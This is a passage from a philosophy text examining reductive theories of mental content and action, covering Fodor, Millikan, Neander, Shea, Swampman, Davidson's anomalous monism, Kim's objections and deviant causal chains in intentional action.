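An error then occurs when R has a cause of the dependent kind. Suppose Anna sees a fox at dusk and thinks it is a dog. Foxes would not produce this thought in her if dogs no longer did, but dogs would still produce it if she learned to recognize foxes. So the thought is about dogs, and she is wrong about the fox.

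The frog case gives a different result. If all flies became large and white, they would no longer cause R, but pellets still would. If the pellets changed in this way instead, flies would still cause R. Neither connection depends on the other, and both depend on the law that small, dark, moving things cause R. On Fodor's conditions, R therefore seems to mean *small, dark, moving thing*, which would mean that the frog is not mistaken when it reacts to a pellet.

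Even this content is in doubt, because small, dark things affect R only through light on the frog's retina. Suppose they always do so by producing the same retinal pattern. If the pattern stopped causing R, small, dark things would stop causing it too. But if small, dark things began to look different, the pattern would still cause R whenever it occurred. By Fodor's conditions, R would then mean the retinal pattern. If many patterns can each produce R, there may be no basic connection on which all the others depend, and R would mean nothing. This is a version of the *distance problem*, the problem of determining which point in the causal chain a response is about. An electrode in the right part of the brain raises a further difficulty, because it would cause R whether or not flies did.

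Several critics suspect that the theory also assumes what it is meant to explain. The theory requires the effect of foxes on Anna to depend on the effect of dogs. The natural explanation for this dependence is that she takes foxes for dogs, but "takes for" is a psychological expression. Fodor can insist that his conditions mention only laws, not what sustains them. That keeps psychological words out of the definition, but it leaves us with no reason to expect any brain state to meet the conditions.

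### Millikan, Neander and Shea on biological function

The thermostat was wrong only in the sense that it didn't do what its makers wanted. Many reductionists now look to evolution for a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's wants. On the most common account, a trait's function is whatever earlier traits of its type did that led natural selection to preserve the type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a pineal gland that is too damaged to secrete melatonin but still has the function of secreting it.

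The appeal to functions is the best reply to the argument from error, because an organ can fail to do what it is for, whereas a disposition cannot be wrong. Lewis's causal roles do not obviously allow for error, at least if a state's role consists of what that very state tends to do, because the state cannot then have the role without the tendency. The appeal to functions still does not supply the "ought" that Kripke wanted. Those who make it regard functions as facts about history, from which no "ought" follows, so the frog has no obligation to avoid pellets.

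Ruth Millikan applied the idea to representation in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984). In her theory, a *producer* makes a representation and a *consumer* responds to it. When a beaver senses danger it splashes its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger at the time and place of the splash, so the splash represents danger at that time and place. A splash without danger is false. Most splashes could be false, as long as enough were true for diving to help on balance. Millikan therefore doesn't need Dretske's requirement that the probability be 1.

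In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that catches prey is the consumer. The consumer's function is to feed the frog, and in the past it did so when R coincided with food. So R represents that there is frog food at that place and time. A pellet is not food, so the frog is wrong about it. Light on the retina does not feed a frog, so R does not represent that light, and the theory therefore also has an answer to the distance problem.

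Karen Neander's theory, developed most fully in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), gives R a different content, based on what the frog's visual system has the function of responding to. Frogs' eyes have never been sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured them for that. It favoured them for responding to things that are small, dark and moving, and on Neander's theory this is what R represents. To rule out the light on the retina as the content, she adds that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse.

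The frog is therefore right about the pellet. It can still make mistakes, as when something large and looming triggers R. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu (1992) illustrates the choice between these theories. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an enjoyable brain state caused by red things. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see the red of the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf, although a kimu might never have seen one and would walk into a pack of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this, and argues that what a state represents need not be what causes it. On Neander's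 theory, the state represents red, which seems the better description of what a kimu sees. It is less clear whether her approach extends to thoughts about things that nobody can see.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives an account of representation that doesn't require a separate producer and consumer. On his view, a system has representations if it meets three requirements. First, it brings about some outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Second, natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival has stabilized that outcome. Third, parts of the system carry information about the surroundings, or mirror their structure, in a way that helps to produce the outcome. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails the first requirement, but one that also responds to light barely meets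 it. A frog that catches flies at many angles and distances plausibly meets it too. Shea determines content in much the same way as Millikan, by what explains past success, which suggests that R represents food and that an R in response to a pellet is an error.

### Whether selection can tell flies from small, dark things

On all these theories, natural selection gives R a content, but they differ on which content. Fodor thought this disagreement was a symptom of a deeper fault. Suppose that every fly in the frog's pond is a small, dark, moving thing, and that nothing else there is. Any frog that catches one catches the other, and leaves the same number of offspring under either description. Yet "selected for catching flies" and "selected for catching small, dark, moving things" are supposed to be different claims. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor compares "selection for" to "belief that", because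 in both cases replacing one description with another of the same things can make a true statement false. But how anyone describes the flies makes no difference to the process of selection.

Sentences with "because" don't always allow such swaps either, so this doesn't show that "selected for" is a psychological expression. *Darwin and Disjunction* also replies to Fodor, arguing that a representation solves a problem of survival only under particular descriptions. Biologists who study how animals forage need those descriptions to state their generalizations.

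A related difficulty, the *aspect problem*, is to determine which feature of a thing a response is about. It remains even if some small, dark things are not flies. Responding to such things helped the frog catch them, catching them fed it, and being fed helped it reproduce. Selection favoured the frog's visual system for the entire sequence. Neander takes the content from the beginning of the sequence and Millikan from nearer the end. Nicholas Agar proposed combining the candidates, so that R represents small, dark, moving food, and Manolo Martínez argued for something like *fly*. Bergman (2021) accepts that the frog's content is indeterminate but argues that human beliefs do not have the same problem. That view is reasonable for frogs, but it means that a theory of belief needs something the frog does not illustrate.

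### Swampman

A theory that relies on history also has consequences for things that have no history. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagines standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. His body breaks up into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him, made of different molecules. The copy, which Davidson calls Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write articles on interpretation, and nobody can tell the difference.

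Davidson holds that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes. Swampman cannot recognize Davidson's friends because he has never met them. He did not learn the sound "house" in connection with houses, so it does not mean *house* when he makes it. In a footnote, Davidson says that Swampman needs time to acquire the right causal history, though he does not say how much. He does not claim that something that came into existence by accident could never think.

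Davidson told the story to support his view that what people think depends partly on their past dealings with the world. The usual theories of biological function have the same result. On these theories, Swampman's eyes and brain have no functions because they have no ancestors, so his states have no content. Likewise, a frog that lightning made out of a log would snap at flies like any other frog, but it would represent nothing, so it could not be wrong about pellets.

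Many people find it incredible that Swampman has no beliefs. If beliefs are defined by their present causal role, as Lewis defines them, he presumably has most of Davidson's beliefs. The intuition that he has mental states is particularly strong for experience. If Swampman has a sensation of red as soon as he appears, then it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content.

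Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken. Water is H2O, so there could not be water that was not H2O, although in 1700 it was natural to suppose there could be. Similarly, if belief is a historical kind of state, a Swampman with beliefs seems possible but is not. This reply is consistent, but it depends on evidence that belief is a historical kind, and the intuition is some evidence that it is not.

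David Papineau replies instead that his theory concerns only the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that anyone who admits that Swampman could have beliefs has given up on reduction. Schulte seems right, because a reduction has to cover possible believers as well as actual ones. Other philosophers change the account of function. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's states could then have content from the start, but critics have attacked this account of function heavily.

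Swampman does not refute supervenience if the physical facts include a thing's history, since his history differs from Davidson's. The case also does not favour Davidson over Millikan, because they agree about Swampman. They disagree about whether one can state in non-psychological terms what his past lacks.

### Whether the theories explain belief

The functional theories define a kind of error without psychological words, so they answer the argument from error as the four steps present it. That argument succeeds against accounts that appeal only to conditioning. It does not rule out that some natural fact could provide a standard of correctness, so Davidson's general claim that no reduction can succeed needs other support.

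Whether R is anything like a belief is a separate question. Tyler Burge objected in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that these theories ascribe representations to plants and bacteria, where doing so adds nothing to the biological explanation. Schulte responds by requiring perceptual constancy, the ability to register an object's size, shape or colour as the same while the light or the distance changes. This requirement would separate perception from mere reaction, but a creature might meet it and still have no beliefs.

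Kingsbury notes that some functional theories cover only very basic representations, while others are meant to extend to beliefs and desires. Papineau's is one of the latter. He defines the content of a desire as the effect that the desire has the biological purpose of producing. The content of a belief is then, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. If a desire for food and a certain belief send someone to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. But the person also has to believe that the fridge is in the kitchen and that its door opens, so Papineau applies the definition to sets of beliefs and identifies each belief's content by comparing the sets that contain it. This treats many attitudes together, as Lewis did. The theory still has trouble with Anna, whose umbrella will keep her dry whether or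 not it is raining. To get *rain* as the content of her belief, Papineau would have to bring in her other desires, such as the desire not to carry an umbrella for nothing, or other actions based on the same belief.

New and abstract thoughts are a further difficulty, because nobody's ancestors survived by thinking about quarks or carburettors. Millikan answers that a mechanism with a function can pass functions on to new products. An octopus may produce a camouflage pattern that no octopus has had before, and the pattern still has the function of hiding it on that particular seabed. A learning mechanism might give a new concept its function in the same way. This outline is promising, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarked in its 2022 revision, no naturalistic theory yet makes clear how people think about democracy or virtue. Frances Egan went further in a comment on *Was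 Psychosemantics a Failure?*, saying that no informational or functional theory singles out contents as fine-grained and determinate as the ones we assume mental representations have.

The belief that Hesperus is shining and the belief that Phosphorus is shining illustrate Egan's point. Functional theories are mostly about what a state refers to, and both beliefs refer to Venus, so something else has to distinguish them, such as the different inferences people draw from each.

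These theories give a plausible account of a simpler kind of representation, one that can be false without the creature ever finding out. This may be part of what belief is. Davidson would add that a believer has to understand that beliefs can be false, but defenders of functional theories can reasonably ask for further argument, especially if they think that infants have beliefs. Even without this requirement, the theories still have to explain how beliefs respond to reasons. When Anna looks out and sees that the street is dry, she stops believing that it is raining, because what she sees is a reason against it. On any of these theories, a frog could represent a fly even if it could never have a reason to change its mind.

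## Rationality and the absence of laws linking mind and body

When Anna gives up her belief about the rain, she does what she ought to do, given what she has seen. No such standard applies to a magnet that swings north. In "Mental Events", Davidson argues that, because of this difference, no strict law connects beliefs with physical states. He then uses the lack of such laws to argue that mental events are physical, whereas most earlier identity theorists had assumed that showing this would require finding laws linking mind and brain.

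### From three principles to an identity

The argument has three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* labels as follows:

- The interaction principle. At least some mental events are causes or effects of physical events. If a sailor sees that a ship is approaching, the ship's approach has caused him to believe it.
- The cause-law principle. Whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two events.
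- The anomalism principle. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

These look inconsistent. If Anna's noticing the rain causes her arm to move towards the umbrella, a strict law must cover the two events, and one would expect it to be a law about noticing. Davidson replies that events are causes however they are described, whereas a law applies to events only under certain descriptions. If an explosion that destroys a bridge is also the most newsworthy event of the day, then the most newsworthy event of the day destroyed the bridge, but no law links newsworthiness with collapsing bridges. The relevant law describes the explosion in other terms, such as heat and pressure.

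This removes the inconsistency and also yields a proof:

1. Anna's noticing the rain causes her arm to move.
2. So there is a strict law that covers these two events under some description of each.
3. That law does not describe Anna's event as a noticing, because no strict law contains mental terms.
4. So it describes her event in physical terms.
5. An event with a physical description is a physical event, so Anna's noticing the rain is a physical event.

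Step 3 excludes purely psychological laws as well as laws that mix the two vocabularies. The purely psychological ones are easy to exclude because non-mental events also affect the mind. A blow to the head can interrupt any train of thought, so no law that mentions only thoughts could be free of exceptions.

The proof applies to every mental event that has a physical cause or effect. Davidson suspects that all mental events do, but he doesn't try to prove it. We also can't tell from the proof which physical event Anna's noticing is. Davidson says that even someone who knew the entire physical history of the world would not necessarily be able to predict or explain a single mental event described as mental.

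Steps 2 and 4 both need more support than Davidson gives them. He at first assumed step 2, the cause-law principle. In 1995 he argued that a description picks out a real change only if it contains the sort of terms that figure in laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that laws with exceptions would be enough to meet this condition. Quantum mechanics is less of a problem for the principle than it seems, since a strict law can be probabilistic as long as it omits nothing that could affect the outcome. Step 4 assumes that only physics can supply strict laws. Davidson sometimes comes close to making this true by definition, but then the claim that no mental term occurs in a strict law would be true by definition too.

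He later weakened the conclusion. In 1999 he wrote that a strict law would describe the forces and matter in a region much larger than a person, and he claimed only that some physical description applies to each mental event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this might amount to little, since "occurred in the Milky Way" is a physical description of a thought.

### Measuring rods and beliefs

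The anomalism principle matters most for reduction, and Davidson leads up to it by considering what it takes to measure length. Write L(x, y) for "x is longer than y". Anyone who measures length relies on the principle that this relation is transitive:

L(x, y) and L(y, z) → L(x, z)

Measurement also requires a test. Let O(x, y) mean that x sticks out beyond y when the two lie side by side with their other ends level. The test is then:

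O(x, y) → L(x, y)

Suppose that rod a sticks out beyond rod b, b beyond c, and c beyond a. By the test, a is longer than b, b is longer than c, and c is longer than a. By transitivity, a is also longer than c, so a and c are each longer than the other, which is impossible.

We could give up transitivity, but then we could no longer rank things by length, let alone assign numbers to them, and it is unclear what would be left of the idea of length. If we gave up the test, it would be unclear what we had meant by "longer". We could also say that the rods are not rigid and changed as we handled them. Davidson thinks nothing forces us to choose any one of these answers. The principles of measurement hold together as a group and are partly *constitutive* of length, meaning they help determine what length is.

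In his view, standards of consistency and good reason do the same for belief. Suppose Bruno says "It's raining" and then hangs out his washing. Perhaps he wants to rinse it, is joking, or means something else by "raining". We look for an interpretation on which his words and actions make sense together, just as we look for an explanation of the rods that preserves the ranking. People can be inconsistent, but only within limits, since too much confusion "leaves nothing to be confused about".

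The comparison supports only half of the argument. Length has constitutive principles, but it also figures in the laws of physics, and Davidson suggests that physics can have laws only because it has such principles. He therefore needs a further difference between length and belief, and he finds it in the kind of principle involved. The principles that govern belief concern what a person has reason to think and do. A physicist assigning a length or a temperature doesn't have to consider what is reasonable from the object's point of view, because objects don't have a point of view.

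### Why a correlation would give way

Suppose that neuroscientists scan a thousand people and find the same pattern of brain activity, N, in everyone who believes that it is raining and in nobody else. They propose a strict law that whoever has N believes that it is raining. Then they scan Bruno, who has N but says it is a dry day, hangs out his washing and leaves his coat at home. Everything else he says and does also fits the belief that it is dry.

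The neuroscientists could keep the law and insist that Bruno believes it is raining. But this "belief" would no longer help anyone make sense of him, and Davidson would say that they were no longer talking about belief. If they agree instead that Bruno believes it is dry, the law has an exception. They could replace N with a more complicated pattern that Bruno lacks, but the new law could fail for the next person, or for Bruno tomorrow. A person's beliefs have to fit with everything else they think, say and do, but a pattern of brain activity does not have to.

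Rough correlations between thoughts and brain states could still be useful. To explain their limits, Davidson borrows Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to green things observed before a certain time and to blue things not observed before then. Every emerald observed before that time is grue, but this is no reason to expect the remaining emeralds to be grue, since they would then have to be blue. Davidson thinks mental and physical terms are mismatched as "emerald" and "grue" are, though less badly. If a thought has usually accompanied a certain brain state, that is a good reason to expect roughly the same in future, but not to think that adding more physical conditions would make the correlation exact.

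Davidson argues that choosing one good interpretation of Bruno would not give us laws that hold relative to it, because we have to be ready to revise any interpretation we choose as Bruno says and does more. An interpretation that never needed revision would have to suit all possible evidence, and we are not in a position to choose one that does. Davidson also believes that several interpretations may fit a person equally well, but he does not rest his case on that, because we could simply pick one.

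This step is open to question because it concerns what interpreters can do. If one interpretation fits all possible evidence about Bruno, it could be true of him even if no one is able to choose it, and a law might then connect what it attributes to him with his brain. Ellis raises a more general form of this worry in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*. He finds that Davidson repeatedly draws conclusions about the nature of belief from the constraints on a successful interpreter, but hardly explains what justifies this inference. It is reasonable if having a belief consists in being correctly interpretable as having it. For someone who thinks beliefs are inner states that interpreters try to detect, Bruno's case is just a conflict between two kinds of evidence.

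Kim (1985) tried to improve the argument by leaving interpreters out of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, his version goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who believes p, and believes that p implies q, believes q. This holds necessarily, since rationality is part of what it is to have beliefs.
2. Suppose that strict laws match the beliefs on each side of this principle with physical states.
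3. Then there is a physical law that links those physical states, and it explains the principle.
4. Physical laws could have been different, so the principle could have failed, which contradicts step 1.

Step 1 is too strong, because people often fail to draw obvious conclusions. It is also a claim about what people will believe, so Davidson would not accept it as a strict law. Step 4 also has a problem, because a necessary truth can follow from truths that could have been otherwise and still be necessary. Kim needs the principle to hold solely because the physical law does, and a reductionist need not grant that.

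### Laws with exceptions

Fodor agrees that psychology has no strict laws, but he doesn't count this against it, because none of the special sciences (those other than basic physics) has them either. One of his examples is the geological generalization that a winding river erodes its outer bank. The river won't do this if it freezes or if someone lines the bank with concrete, and geologists could never list all the exceptions in geological terms. The generalization still explains why valleys have the shapes they do.

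Davidson accepts laws of this kind, both within psychology and between psychology and physics, so he can accept that people who believe they are pregnant tend to stop smoking. But Fodor's comparison makes psychology's lack of strict laws less remarkable. If geology lacks them because so many things can interfere with a river, the same may be true of psychology, and rationality may have nothing to do with it. William Child (1993) looked for a difference between the two in the complicated background that explanations of people's actions require. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, whether a match lights also depends on an enormous number of conditions.

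Stueber (2019) notes in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes* that Davidson later acknowledged that biology also uses causal concepts unsuited to strict laws. Davidson still considered belief and desire irreducible in principle in a way that biological concepts are not. He cannot defend that claim by appealing to the lack of strict laws, so he has to return to the norms of rationality.

### Making rationality part of the causal role

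Lewis would dispute the argument from norms itself. He defines belief by its causal role and includes rationality in that role, because he takes it to be common knowledge that beliefs and desires tend to cause behaviour that would serve the desires if the beliefs were true. Such a theory might also include the claim that believing p and that p implies q tends to cause a person to believe q. Once variables replace the psychological words, this claim describes a causal pattern that neurons could have. Interpreters would still look for a rational pattern in what people say and do, but they would find one because the states that occupy these roles produce it.

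Lewis can explain the case of Bruno too. In the first thousand people, N had the role of the belief that it is raining. In Bruno, it has a different role, since it leads him to talk of sunshine and hang washing on the line. The proposed law failed because it included the pattern but not the role, and a law that included the role might not fail.

John McDowell (1985) answered this approach by arguing that simple deductions are a misleading example. Rationality also requires us to believe what all our evidence taken together supports, and to act on everything relevant that we know. McDowell thinks that our grasp of these principles may always be imperfect, so nobody can list all the rational standards for a causal theory to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this goes beyond Davidson, who treats the standards as stable enough to state. It also objects that the standards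 concern what people *ought* to think, while a law would only have to state what they *will* think. There may be no complete rule for how Anna should weigh a weather forecast against the look of the sky, even if exact laws govern how she does weigh them.

Davidson and Lewis therefore disagree about whether a tendency to conform to a norm is enough to make someone subject to it. Kripke's sceptic raised the same question about Bruno's addition. Davidson denies that such a tendency is enough, but "Mental Events" does not prove him right, and it gives anyone who finds Lewis's definition plausible no reason to abandon it.

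### Kim's objection about causal work

Even philosophers who accept that there are no strict psychophysical laws may object that Davidson's account seems to leave mental properties with no causal role. On his account, Anna's noticing the rain is a physical event, and a strict physical law covers it and the movement of her arm. The event's physical properties therefore seem to be enough to produce the movement, and it is hard to see what difference it makes that the event is also a *noticing*. When a loud gunshot kills someone, the shot causes the death but its loudness plays no part, and Kim and others argue that Davidson leaves mental properties in the same position. According to Kim's more general principle of *explanatory exclusion* (1989), an event with a sufficient physical explanation cannot also have a separate mental one, unless the mental properties are identical to the physical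 ones or strict laws connect the two.

In "Thinking Causes" (1993), Davidson begins by rejecting the question, on the grounds that events cause other events and properties, mental or physical, don't cause anything. His example, quoted in *The Properties of Singular Causation*, is that calling the American invasion of Panama "Operation Just Cause" did not change its consequences. Similarly, describing the event in Anna as a noticing doesn't change what it causes.

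This is consistent, and it answers the charge that mental events are not causes at all, since under the interaction principle some of them are. But it is still reasonable to ask which properties of a cause matter to its effect. Stueber gives the example of stomach ulcers. Scientists want to know not only that a certain bacterium causes them, but also why it can do so in the acid of the stomach. Davidson's view of causation has little room for the second question.

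He also has an answer for readers who think that properties do matter. If two events differ mentally, supervenience guarantees that they also differ physically, and physical differences affect what events cause. He concludes that mental properties make a difference too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this gets the dependence backwards. A flagpole's shadow, for example, cannot change unless something else does, such as the pole or the position of the sun, but the shadow's length does not affect the pole or the sun.

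Davidson's best answer is that reasons explain something that physics does not. If we ask Jane why she raised her hand, and she says that activity in her brain made her muscles contract, we will think she has misunderstood us. We wanted to know why she *waved*, and she did so because she wanted to greet a friend. On this view, mental properties help explain intentional actions. But the answer does not help when a thought explains something that is not an action, as when a decision to drink explains why a glass moves, or when a patient's expectation that a pill will help seems to relieve pain. Kim's objection still applies to these cases because the effect to be explained is physical.

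Kim can answer the charge that the objection would also deprive a river's bends of any role in wearing away its bank. He can say that a bend is just an arrangement of water and earth, so its effects are the effects of that arrangement. Davidson cannot say this about belief, because he denies that it reduces to anything physical. Anyone who wants beliefs, as such, to help explain why bodies move therefore has a reason to hope that Davidson is wrong about this.

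### The reductions the argument excludes

If Davidson's argument is sound, there is no strict law that everyone in a certain kind of physical state believes that it is raining, or that everyone who believes this is in that kind of state. Belief would then not be identical to any kind of brain state, and no one could define it in the vocabulary of physics, because a correct definition would have no exceptions.

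Neuroscientists could still use rough correlations to guess what people are thinking. Physicists could explain a particular mental event if they knew which physical event it was, though Davidson denies that they could explain mental events as a class.

It is less clear whether the argument excludes laws that mention *everything* physical about a person. By supervenience, a complete physical description of Anna, her history and her surroundings seems to guarantee that she believes it is raining. "Whoever fits this description believes that it is raining" then looks like a strict law of the kind Davidson denies. It would be useless for prediction, because nobody else is likely to fit the description, but it would still be strict. Davidson suggested in 1993 that mental properties depend on physical ones only when other things are equal. That would avoid the contradiction, though it may make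 the dependence too weak to satisfy a materialist. McLaughlin (2015) considers a dilemma that many attribute to Kim, on which Davidson's supervenience is either too weak to state how the mental depends on the physical or strong enough to contradict anomalous monism. He concludes that this dilemma is false but that a related one is unresolved.

The argument also has less force against definitions in terms of biological function or causal role. "Was selected for" is not an expression of physics, and biology may have no strict laws either. So belief could be defined as a state with a certain function even if no strict law mentioned beliefs or functions. To rule this out, Davidson would have to apply the argument from norms directly to functions and claim that, whatever its function, a state is not the belief that it is raining unless it fits rationally with the person's other attitudes. Millikan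 could accept this requirement and reply that natural selection favoured beliefs partly because they fit together in this way.

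## Intention and the right kind of causation

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson held that acting with an intention is just having a belief and a desire that make one act. If so, anyone who could define belief and desire without psychological words might seem to need little more to define intention. Davidson thought at the time that the definition of intention could be completed, but within ten years he had given up hope of this.

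### Reasons as causes

A man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light. Davidson calls the reason that explains his action his *primary reason*. It consists of a *pro attitude* towards actions of some kind (here a want, but it could be a sense of duty or a passing urge) and a belief that the action is of that kind. Flipping the switch also alerts a prowler the man knows nothing about. Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions. The man's reason explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, so he did only the first intentionally.

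Many philosophers of the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, denied that explaining an action by the agent's reasons is a causal explanation. They thought that giving someone's reason makes sense of what he did by placing it in a wider pattern, as when we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal a turn. Davidson agreed that reasons do this, but thought the account left out the difference between having a reason and acting on it. Suppose a man poisons Charles, who is in pain, and wants both to spare him the pain and to get him out of the way. Either desire would make sense of the poisoning, but the man may have acted on only one of them. According to Davidson, the desire he acted on is the one that caused him to act. Davidson's opponents had no other account of the "because" in "he did it because he wanted to spare Charles pain", though this does not prove that Davidson was right.

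A. I. Melden objected that wants cannot cause actions, because a cause must be logically distinct from its effect and nobody can describe wanting to turn on the light without mentioning turning on the light. Davidson replied that only the descriptions are logically connected. For example, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true, but the fire still had a cause.

On this theory, someone does A with the intention of doing B only if:

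1. he has a pro attitude towards doing B;
2. he believes that by doing A he will do B, or make it more likely;
3. this attitude and this belief cause him to do A.

Condition 3 excludes a cook who wants a tastier stew and believes sage would help, but drops in the sage only because someone bumps his hand. The conditions include no intentions or acts of will. In 1963, Davidson held that a phrase like "the intention of pleasing his mother" does not refer to anything in the person's mind. If James goes to church with that intention, the phrase just describes his going more fully.

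Di Nucci notes that Davidson proposed his conditions only as necessary. A reduction needs conditions that are also sufficient, and Davidson's are not.

### The climber

In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. A pro attitude and a related belief have together caused his hold to loosen, but he never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally. Cases like this, in which the right attitudes cause the matching movement in the wrong way, are known as *deviant causal chains*.

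Daniel Bennett's example of a deviant chain is less damaging than the climber's case. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman did not, in any straightforward sense, kill his victim intentionally, but he did fire the gun intentionally, and the causal chain became deviant only after that. The climber did nothing intentionally, so his case threatens the account of what an action is, not just of which results of an action are intentional.

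Adding a step between the climber's attitudes and the movement of his hand doesn't help. We could require the attitudes to cause a further want, to loosen his hold now, and this want to cause the movement. Davidson answers that we would then have to ask how the attitudes caused the new want, and how that want caused his hand to open. Replacing the want with an intention doesn't help either, as Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* The climber could decide to let go and be so horrified by his decision that his hand goes limp before he can carry it out.

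Davidson's formula in "Intending" (1978) is that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way". If the right way is whatever way makes an action intentional, the formula is empty, because it defines intentional actions as those caused in the way intentional actions are. If we try to say more, we use psychological terms again. We might require that the attitudes cause the movement through a course of practical reasoning, or that the climber let go because he saw some point in it. The philosopher Bill Brewer's diagnosis also relies on such terms. In his version, the climber's belief and desire give her a reason to let go, but Brewer says that this fact about them plays no part in causing her to do so. That seems correct, but a reduction also has to explain what "giving a reason" is.

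Alvin Goldman tried to avoid the choice by leaving it to neurophysiologists to find out what the right way is. Keil objects that nature does not divide causal chains into normal and deviant ones. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which have no chemical property in common and are grouped together only because nobody wanted them. This is a good objection if physics and chemistry are the only sciences available. It is weaker against someone who accepts biological functions, who could say that the climber's system for controlling his muscles did not evolve to make him let go out of nerves.

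Davidson had a further reason for pessimism. A complete list of conditions would give us a law that whoever meets them acts intentionally. If we state the law in psychological terms, we have to add provisos, such as that the person has no overriding want, and the only sign that a want is overriding may be that it overrides the others. If we state it in physical terms, it connects the physical with the mental, and Davidson had argued in "Mental Events" that there are no strict laws of that kind.

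### Plans, sensitivity and control

Other philosophers have been more hopeful, but their repairs need testing on the climber and on a harder case, which Christopher Peacocke discusses in *Holistic Explanation* (1979). Suppose the nerves to Bruno's arm no longer work, but a neurophysiologist can read from his brain exactly what movement he intends. Bruno, who knows nothing of this, intends to raise his arm. On this occasion, she decides to stimulate his muscles to produce the movement. His arm goes up, but many philosophers deny that he raised it.

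One repair requires events to match the agent's plan. Myles Brand and Alfred Mele both give plans an important place in their accounts of action. This handles the gunman's case, since his plan did not include the pigs. The climber's case is harder, because he may have planned only to let go, and that is what happened. Even if he planned to let go on the count of three, his nerve might happen to fail on three. Keil adds that every course of events departs a little from the agent's plan, and that plans leave out most of the details. Bruno planned to raise his arm, and it rose. His plan did not include the neurophysiologist, but other people's plans to raise their arms don't include nerves and muscles either.

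We want to say that the climber's movement fitted his plan although he was not *following* it. But people follow plans intentionally, so a definition of intentional action that relied on following a plan would be circular. A plan is also a psychological state with a content, closely related to intention, so such a definition would not even be in terms of belief and desire alone.

Peacocke's own proposal, which John Bishop developed in *Natural Agency* (1989), is that the movement must be sensitive to the content of the intention. If the agent had intended a slightly different movement, a correspondingly different one would have occurred. This condition excludes the climber's case, because his nerves would have loosened his grip in the same way even if he had intended to open his hand slowly or one finger at a time. It also captures what is right in Brewer's diagnosis, since the climber's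 desire and belief mattered only because they frightened him.

The requirement does not exclude the case of Bruno, because the neurophysiologist produces exactly whatever movement Bruno intends. Peacocke therefore added that the causal chain must not run through another person's intentions, and Bishop added a narrower condition of the same kind. Either addition makes the definition mention someone else's intentional agency. The alternative is to accept that Bruno raised his arm. This is less strange than it sounds, since if a machine did the neurophysiologist's job, we would probably say that Bruno had an artificial nerve. We hesitate because the neurophysiologist could have decided not to help.

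Sensitivity is not itself a psychological notion, since an oven's heat depends on the setting of its dial in much the same way. But the repair requires the movement to depend on the *content* of an intention, so it avoids psychological notions only if someone has already explained in non-psychological terms what gives an intention its content.

More recent work appeals to guidance or control. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, quotes Harry Frankfurt's complaint that causal theories are implausible because they distinguish actions from mere happenings entirely by what went on beforehand. Frankfurt thought the difference lies in whether the person guides the movement as it happens. Joshua Shepherd, in *The Shape of Agency* (2021), argues roughly that an agent has control to the extent that her behaviour would still fit her intention across a large and well-chosen range of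 circumstances. The climber had no such control. If the rope had caught on his glove, his nervousness would not have made him shake it free, whereas a climber who meant to let go would have done so.

This approach also makes sense of Bruno's case. He has much the same control over his arm as he would with an artificial nerve if the neurophysiologist can be relied on to help whenever he intends to move. If she helps only when she feels like it, he has little control, even when she does help. Control comes in degrees, which fits our uncertainty about the case.

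Engineers talk about control without using psychological words, and an autopilot controls an aircraft whether or not it has a mind. But many things in a person's body are under control without being under the *person's* control. Frankfurt's example is the widening of the pupils when the light fades. To exclude such cases, Shepherd needs control that serves the person's intentions, so his account also takes intentions and their contents for granted. He also needs some way to choose the range of circumstances in which control is judged. Failing in an earthquake should not count against the climber's control, but failing in a light breeze should. Choosing the circumstances that are biologically normal might avoid psychology, but choosing those the agent was prepared for would not.

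If we take intentions for granted, sensitivity and control together come closer to defining intentional action than Davidson's despair would suggest. They do not show how to eliminate psychological terms, because the problem of content remains, but every reduction of belief faces that problem too. Deviant chains therefore add less to the case against reduction than they may seem to. Stueber would disagree, because he argues that attitudes are reasons only in virtue of how they fit with the rest of a person's attitudes. On his view, no feature of the particular attitudes that cause a movement could explain what it is for them to cause it *as reasons*. If he is right, the climber example illustrates a difficulty that again comes from the role of rationality in belief and desire.

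### Intending without acting

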